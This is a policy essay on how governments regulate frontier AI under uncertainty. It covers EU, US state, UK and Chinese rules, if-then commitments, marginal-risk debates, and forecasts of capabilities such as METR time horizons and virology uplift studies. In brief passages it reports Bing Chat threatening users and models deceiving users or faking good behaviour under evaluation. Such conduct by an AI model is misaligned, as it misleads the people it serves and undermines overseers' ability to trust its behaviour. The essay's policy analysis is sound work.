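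It is also unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that its safety team had 38 people and its compliance team had 34. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. Meta had not, so it must demonstrate compliance another way, and the AI Office must assess whether it has done so.

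The EU has postponed its rules for certain "high-risk" systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). High-risk systems include software for hiring and judging creditworthiness, so critics of the Bletchley summit could cite the delay as a better example of politicians neglecting known harms than anything Sunak did.

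### The Seoul thresholds and the case for only watching

Much of what is in the European code began as promises by AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

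As written, this promise is stricter than most legislation because it covers development as well as release. But each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the promise. Governments at the summit said they would also work on thresholds before the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and several companies had not published their frameworks by the Paris meeting, which was their deadline.

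Lawmakers later built on these frameworks. The European code and SB 53 both require companies to set their own thresholds and explain them. This allows thresholds to be updated as the field changes, whereas a figure fixed by statute might be out of date in a year. It also allows a company to change a threshold that its next model is about to cross, although both regimes require it to give reasons for the change.

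Two months after Seoul, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) drew a milder conclusion from the same uncertainty. Biden's 2023 order had asked the department to advise on models whose weights anyone can download. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), the NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government not restrict the open models then available, but collect evidence, set thresholds for specific risk indicators and be ready to act if a model crossed them.

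One objection is that nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. The NTIA responded largely with an argument about marginal risk. It said the open models of 2024 had not been shown to add much to what people could do with closed models or a search engine, while researchers, small firms and security teams clearly benefited from them.

That was a fair assessment in 2024. Whether it holds for later models depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If the gap is some months, officials who test the leading closed models can learn in advance what capabilities will soon be available to download. To use that warning, they need to be testing those models already and have some power to act before open models catch up. The NTIA's plan called for both but couldn't guarantee either.

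### California's veto

California came closest to a law that could stop a model's release. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down fully. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued, but the bill did not require the state to test any models.

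Shortly before the final votes, legislators changed the standard that developers had to meet. Earlier versions of the bill had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. An honest developer might never have been able to give that assurance, because tests are bad at proving that an ability is absent. The amended bill instead required "reasonable care", meaning that the developer had to behave sensibly given what it could find out. This was a considerable improvement, and it made the bill much less like the precautionary rule that its opponents continued to attack.

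Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and would have applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

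DeepSeek soon proved Newsom right about model size. But that was a reason to add a second trigger to the bill rather than veto it, since a law that misses some dangerous models still covers the rest. His point about settings is weaker. A developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know at release where people will use it, and someone who plans to attack a power station with it won't say so in advance. In the veto's favor, SB 1047 threatened heavy penalties on the basis of very uncertain tests, and some of its costs would have fallen on developers of open models, who cannot control what others do with the weights. Those were real objections to how strict the bill was, and the next bill was weaker in response.

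### The cost of inaction

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state design something better. One of the group's three leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes published the group's final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The group argued that evidence-based policy should not be limited to harm that has already happened. People can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. The group also cited the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies knew more about the dangers than they told the public, and where earlier disclosure might have prevented a great deal of later harm and litigation. It wrote that it was uncertain whether the people who speculate about the most extreme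 AI risks are right, but that if they are, inaction now would have extremely serious consequences.

Taken alone, that sentence would justify almost anything, since one can say the same of any imagined catastrophe, however unlikely. The nuclear comparison is of limited help because physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do. The group's historical cases support a narrower and stronger point, that when a developer knows things the public doesn't, requiring it to disclose them is useful and imposes little burden, even if the danger turns out to be small. The group's recommendations stayed close to that point and were mainly transparency, assessment by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

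The group thought trigger thresholds based on a company's general features were usually undesirable. It considered computing power the most attractive cost-based measure, but best used in combination with other measures.

### Disclosure instead of testing

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, what thresholds they use and whether they involve outside testers. A catastrophic risk is one that could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also follow their own framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

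Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. All frontier developers, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they are using internally, which gives the state some information about models before their release.

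SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or give officials the power to test them. Its trigger still relies on size, so it does nothing about the small, specialised models Newsom described in his veto message. It also adds a condition on revenue, the kind of company-level measure his experts had doubted. His willingness to sign suggests that he objected less to the trigger than to its consequences, and that he could accept a crude trigger if it led only to paperwork.

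A published framework lets researchers and journalists catch a company that breaks its commitments, and the fine gives the company some reason to keep them. But the state sees only what the developer's own tests found. If those tests missed a capability, even an accurate disclosure won't reveal it.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter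 deadline than SB 53's, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. This was the second time an American state had considered a ban based on uncertain risks and settled for disclosure. The disclosure rules may not last either, since Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Britain and China

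Britain did more than any other country to make the case for early testing, but it has not put it into law. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that month repeated the intention. The government then repeatedly delayed the bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding it back partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and later that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Neither reason concerned the models' capabilities. In December 2026 there was still no such law, and UK AISI depended on companies' cooperation.

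China put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 but had not passed a comprehensive one by December 2026. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, supports AI research and calls in general terms for better monitoring of its risks. But China has required checks before release for longer than anyone else. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard set a minimum of 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and a pass rate of at least 90% for sampled answers.

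In China, public influence triggers the testing requirement, and most of the listed risks are outputs the authorities already know they don't want from a chatbot, such as forbidden political content, discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. A model could pass with a perfect score and still be very good at breaking into a power grid. So China, which has the firmest rule on testing before release, adopted it mainly for reasons other than uncertainty about capabilities.

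## 2025: the dispute over acting before the evidence is in

European and American lawmakers, unlike the Chinese authorities, were trying to guard against AI abilities nobody had seen yet. In 2025, researchers and policy analysts argued about whether a government should do that at all. Few opposed testing, but they disagreed about how far a government should go before anyone has shown a danger, and about who should have to produce the evidence.

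### The evidence dilemma

Bengio (2025) warned in the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". But waiting for stronger evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI capabilities jumped suddenly.

The survey shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. Its 96 experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the survey came out in January, OpenAI announced early results from a model called o3, which did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and science. On a test of abstract reasoning, it scored at a level Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note saying there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks from o3.

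In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed their description of the danger of acting too early to "entrenching ineffective interventions". The new wording makes it more important to know whether governments can undo early measures, because an entrenched rule stays in place, while one that is merely unnecessary wastes money only until somebody repeals it.

The dilemma is real for expensive measures that are hard to reverse, but much milder for cheap ones that a government can drop the next year. Much of the argument in 2025 was about which measures belong in which group.

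### Waiting as a way of not acting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a government that demands too much evidence before acting will find the evidence harder to get. They were responding to people such as Governor Newsom, who called for evidence-based rules when he vetoed SB 1047, and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new kinds of regulation until researchers understood the marginal risks of AI.

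Their main reason is that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down. An engineer's email warning a supervisor about a flaw may later help someone who sues the company, so lawyers advise their clients to avoid creating such records. Without a duty to document risks, a developer that looks hard for problems can end up worse off than one that doesn't look.

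A good record can mislead, too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

Casper and colleagues separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They argue that poor understanding can be a fair reason to put off a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule at once, because process rules produce understanding. They list 15 process measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, by setting up a government institute.

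This argument is persuasive about record-keeping, and it adds to the value-of-information result from economics, which assumes that somebody is willing to collect the information. It is less persuasive about independent assessments. These are formally process rules, but if a bad result makes releasing a model politically impossible, the assessment works like a ban. Casper and colleagues reply that any later restriction would happen because the information had persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. That reply is good when the information is accurate, but false alarms also persuade people. In the worked example of a fairly good test, about 70% of the models it flagged were harmless.

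They also compare calls for more AI evidence with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies ran to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people sometimes ask for evidence in bad faith, but not that the existing evidence on AI is good enough. By the mid-1960s strong statistics linked smoking to lung cancer, while nobody in early 2025 had comparable evidence linking AI to mass casualties. There are also incentives to exaggerate the danger. A company may attract investors by describing its model as frighteningly capable, and a safety researcher may attract grants the same way. Compulsory documentation would help outsiders detect both exaggeration and concealment.

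The narrower claim, that governments should make developers produce evidence, has gained support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cited the evidence dilemma to support its disclosure measures. In August 2026, AI researchers used *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* to ask policymakers for more transparency and reporting from frontier developers.

### Marginal risk

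*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticized, among others, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, which argued that if a government pursues "highly committal policy", the risks in question should "meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues said the article's milestones were too vague to tell when a government had reached them, and complained that five of the article's authors had not disclosed their ties to AI businesses.

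In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others published a more specific proposal, which included a list of such ties. They want governments to encourage developers to test models before release with the help of trusted outsiders, who should disclose who paid them, how much time they had and whether they were free to publish bad results. They would require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, because someone who breaks a model's safeguards to study misuse usually violates the company's terms of service and may lose access or be sued. Their position is close to Casper's, except that Casper would be willing to require testing rather than only encourage it.

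They decide which risks matter by marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond existing technology such as search engines. This often favors safeguards outside the model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to buy materials, so a government can have suppliers screen orders, which also stops people who never used AI.

The decision to act can depend heavily on what a model is compared with. Suppose 5% of novices can complete some dangerous task with a search engine, and each new generation of models raises that figure by 4 percentage points. A rule that responds to a 10-point increase will never apply if officials compare each model with its predecessor. If they keep comparing with the search engine, the rule applies at the third model, which is 12 points above the search engine figure. Comparing a model with its predecessor still helps show whether withholding that particular model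 would achieve anything, but it can't show how far the danger has grown overall.

Casado demands that regulators understand the marginal risk before they act. Measuring that risk takes early access to models and a control group of people working without them, so a government that accepted his condition would have to begin by testing.

### Resilience instead of control

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless, because there are no past cases against which to check the estimate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they advised governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself and to address catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover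 from it.

Their doubt about probabilities is fair when applied to human extinction, but much less so when applied to whether next year's model will be able to break into a company network, because testers have several years of results to go on. The same doubt also weakens the case of anyone who is sure that the risk is small. An official deciding whether to pay for a test needs only a rough range of probabilities.

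The argument for resilience is stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan set it out in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that because AI's abilities surprise even its developers, extraordinary measures are justified, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it responds to anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't themselves responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons meet that description and have been enormously expensive, but they can at least be enforced, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, since the techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best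 closed ones. So a government that relied on control would have to license each release, limit open models, and keep tightening both restrictions.

They point out that society has coped with superhuman hacking tools before. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it crashes, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools have been free to download for years and have helped defenders more than attackers.

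The comparison with fuzzers is helpful but too favourable to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. A fuzzer finds a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether it can be turned into an attack. A model that can do that part too supplies the skill that used to be scarce. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were rough, with 15-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government is not very good at. This is a large concession, because it means they are comparing flawed controls with a resilience programme that mostly doesn't exist.

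Testing fits better with resilience than Thompson's debate with its advocates might suggest, since tests of closed models give defenders early warning of what people will soon be able to download. Delaying access fits less well. Ed Tarnowski, in the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026), warns that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the strongest tools, the longer they stay vulnerable. Giving defenders a model before everyone else avoids much of this problem, but a company or government has to test the model first to know that early access is worth giving.

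### Freedom until harm is shown

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be able to build things without first asking for approval. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that European regulation treats technology companies as "guilty until proven innocent". In the R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future*, he credits the freer American policy of the 1990s for the United States being home to 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies. He agrees that the future of AI is very uncertain, but thinks the answer is to experiment and adapt, not to "freeze, pause, or smother innovation".

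This is a theory of how societies learn as well as a defence of business, and it is right for most products. People who buy a bad writing assistant notice and switch to another. The comparison with Europe is weaker evidence than he suggests, because European companies also had less venture capital and a market divided by language. The best-known European rules, such as the data-protection regulation that took effect in 2018, also came after American companies already dominated the market.

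Learning by trial has the same weakness as Gans's case for learning through use, since the first sign of harm may be a successful attack. Thierer allows for such cases, according to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, because he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". Tests before release are meant to show whether a new model poses such a threat, so his exception is of little use without testing.

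He also points out that the United States has 441 federal agencies, many of which already oversee AI in their own fields. This existing oversight is a good reason not to write a new law on medical software. But the agencies that regulate medicines or aircraft have no particular reason to examine a general-purpose model for hacking skills, and would usually encounter it only after release.

His complaint about guilt and innocence applies to a licensing system, under which a company may not sell its model until an official approves it, but not to British testing, which lets the company release the model whatever the testers find.

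### Mistakes that stay and companies that benefit

Even people who expect AI to be dangerous worry that early rules will lock in early mistakes. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems. According to Thierer, the state's governor later called on Congress to override state AI laws, and in 2025 legislators voted to delay the Colorado law because of its costs and confusing provisions. Thierer rightly treats this as a warning against hasty laws. But legislators delayed the law before it took effect, so it is a poor example of a mistake being locked in.

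Much the same has happened elsewhere. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, New York's legislators agreed to weaken the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems. So far, early AI rules have been fairly easy to undo, and the more common problem has been that they disappeared before anyone could learn much from them.

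Lock-in is a bigger danger for technical details. If a statute prescribes a particular test, developers will train their models to do well on it, and officials may have to keep using it long after it stops measuring anything useful. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring testing in law and letting an agency choose the test.

Winter and Bullock base a policy on this idea in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but to hire testers, acquire powers to demand information, protect whistleblowers and write definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. Like the official case for early testing, their argument rests on the time it takes to build competence.

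They say that this would place only negligible burdens on companies, which is doubtful because their list includes compulsory government testing, and a test can delay a release. They also argue that the stakes are so high that almost anything that improves the odds even slightly is worth doing. Like the British officials' phrase "regardless of likelihood", this reasoning doesn't help a minister with five proposals and money for one programme choose between them.

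Critics also worry that compliance rules favor incumbents. Thierer borrows the phrase "paperwork favors the powerful". A compliance department costing $2 million a year takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Exemptions like the one in California's SB 53 protect small companies but can miss a dangerous model. The government could instead do the testing and pay for it, which would remove most of the cost to companies but not the delay. The critics' worry is a good reason to prefer a well-funded public tester to requiring a long list of documents from each company.

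### If-then commitments

Some of these disagreements are about timing. One official may think that AI will be able to guide a terrorist within a year, and another that it won't for decades. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that the two can still agree on an if-then rule. The worried official expects the rule to bring in safeguards soon, while the sceptical one expects it to require little more than some tests. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend such rules, which are common in fiscal, climate and disaster policy.

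Karnofsky gives an example of a threshold for weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses it if its advice would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The company may then offer the model only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from getting such advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it may not release the model or even keep it.

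Testers cannot run an experiment in which people attempt the dangerous task itself, but they can run an uplift study with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. A less expensive option is to ask the model questions that are easier than the real task, on the reasoning that a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold.

Suppose testers give 50 novices the model and a harmless task of the right difficulty. With so few people, the result only narrows the true success rate to a range. The table shows that range at 95% confidence and what two versions of the rule would require.

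| Novices who succeed | Likely range of the true rate | Safeguards if more than 10% succeed | Safeguards unless the whole range is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% | No | No |
| 1 of 50 | 0.4% to 10.5% | No | Yes |
| 4 of 50 | 3% to 19% | No | Yes |
| 8 of 50 | 8% to 29% | Yes | Yes |

The versions differ on the two middle rows, where the test results are inconclusive. In 2025 several companies roughly followed the stricter version by adding safeguards because tests could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices. A larger study would make inconclusive results less likely but take longer, and the usual reason not to run one would be the launch date.

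Both versions fail if the test is weak. Suppose the testers give the novices only a plain chat window, none of the 50 succeeds, and the company releases the model without extra safeguards. Two months later somebody connects it to planning software and has it check its own advice, and the novices' true success rate rises to 20%. Nobody has broken the commitment, but the model now poses the danger the commitment was meant to prevent, and if the company has published the weights, it can't add the safeguards. To reduce this risk, Karnofsky recommends skilled elicitation and a safety buffer. Tests can also overstate a model's capability if it has memorised the answers to similar questions.

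A vague threshold causes trouble even if the test is good. For example, a company might promise to act if a model gives novices "meaningful" help, then find that four of 50 novices succeed with the model and one of 50 succeeds with only a search engine. One manager says that the model quadrupled the success rate. Another says that it made a difference to three people, and that even a useless model would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. Both are right, and the promise doesn't settle which interpretation the company should act on. If a launch is planned for the following week, the company will probably choose the second.

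Karnofsky acknowledges other limits. If-then rules suit a few large disasters better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. Voluntary promises are unlikely to survive strong competition, and some may need an escape clause that lets a company stop complying when a less careful rival is about to overtake it, which is also when the promise would matter most. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try the method and that governments could start turning it into regulation after about two years, around autumn 2026. In a later article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky urged companies to publish their safety practices early and improve them through use, as they do with products.

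*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more radical criticism. It argues that if people had written such commitments in 2020, they might well have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its users or faked good behaviour. Models have since done such things, and no pause followed, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. This conclusion is too hasty, because researchers have learned a lot since 2020 and some old thresholds may have been badly chosen. But a company can use the same argument to drop a threshold it finds inconvenient. The best protection is to make the company explain any change before it has seen the test results for its next model.

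### Where critics accept testing

Many critics of AI regulation accept that the government should test models before release, though they often say so only in passing. Narayanan was among the researchers who asked governments in July 2025 to encourage such tests. The James Madison Institute, which opposes giving federal officials coercive power over models, recommends the existing voluntary tests at CAISI instead. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thinks even a federal law on frontier models could do good if it replaced the separate state laws.

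| Critic | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Voluntary tests before release, transparency rules, audits, legal protection for safety research | A licensing system, strict limits on open models |
| Thierer | CAISI as overseer of frontier model safety, with more money and authority; perhaps federal transparency rules | State rules for frontier models, approval before release |
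| James Madison Institute | Voluntary tests at CAISI | Coercive federal review |
| Londono | One federal framework | Separate state rules alongside it |

They object to the power to stop a release. President Trump's June 2026 order set up voluntary reviews and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as NPR reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), was relieved that the order avoided the kind of approval that new drugs need. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), attacked a September 2026 bill that would pause AI development indefinitely, create a federal AI department and allow prison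 sentences of up to 20 years.

The centrist think tank Third Way supports the power that these critics reject. Its paper *Check Before Launch* argues that a company can withdraw from voluntary review at any time, and that a model that fails a compulsory review should stay off the market.

Both sides cited a Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by blocking everyone's access, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Cato called the directive a failure to respect the rule of law, and Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, warned that unexplained orders of this kind would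 make companies slow to release new models. Third Way cited the directive as a reason for a compulsory system.

Third Way has the stronger argument in this exchange. The United States had no licensing law in June 2026, but the government still stopped two models, without a published threshold or a test that the company could have tried to pass. Critics who want to prevent such orders need to offer officials an alternative for when a test finds a serious danger. An if-then rule with a narrow threshold, a time limit and a right of appeal would restrict companies less than an order that can come at any time.

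## 2022 to 2026: how forecasts of new abilities turned out

Governments cited uncertainty about future models as a reason to act. Since 2022 researchers have collected forecasts that help show how large that uncertainty was, and many of the forecast dates have now passed. Forecasters mostly expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did. But they overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

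### A forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some participants were experts in one of these fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a track record of accurate predictions. The institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

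| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 3 in 100,000, but that assumes the results were independent. Anyone who expected slow progress in AI was likely to be wrong on all four questions, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

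The forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule either. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so ministers can't settle the argument about catastrophe by asking the most accurate forecasters.

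### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model could do it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

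The participants' forecasts were off by five years or more on a question that a test could settle almost immediately. They knew biology well, but many evidently didn't know how good the latest models had become.

The experts thought safeguards could remove nearly nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if there were also protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of customers who order synthetic DNA.

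A later experiment had the opposite result. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the others also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

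| Group | With internet only | With internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI helped a little, but it does rule out anything like 27%. Virologists, who know this work best, made the least accurate forecasts.

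After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the estimates moved much closer together. Such an experiment is therefore useful to a government even if it finds no danger, because it reduces disagreement among officials' advisers.

Officials who relied only on the written virology test would have correctly concluded that AI was progressing faster than experts thought, but they could easily have overestimated what that progress meant for novices in 2025.

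### Measuring ability in hours

Exam scores are a poor way to track progress over several years, because models eventually get nearly everything right. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can do. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to a model six times and fits a curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

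If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a quarter of h.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are by how long they take people, not by how long the model works on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore be completely reliable at one dangerous task while failing at another that takes a person equally long.

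*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. It reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons had been doubling every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November the doubling time was 3.6 months and recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could do tasks that take a person about a working week.

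The longest measured horizon at the end of 2025 was about five hours. A forecaster who started there would have reached very different results for a year later, depending on which doubling time they used:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 35 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 50 hours |

Simply extrapolating METR's January estimate gives a figure close to a working week. As in the tournament, people who used more judgement did no better. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding reasonably compelling arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5's was little more than two. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile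 of 40. The next month Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her guess to more than 100. If a working week is 40 hours, November's result was at the 80th percentile of her first forecast and well below her second guess, although METR had changed the tasks again by then.

### How much the horizon can tell a government

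The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Its November update added longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates because timing people for a week or more is impractical.

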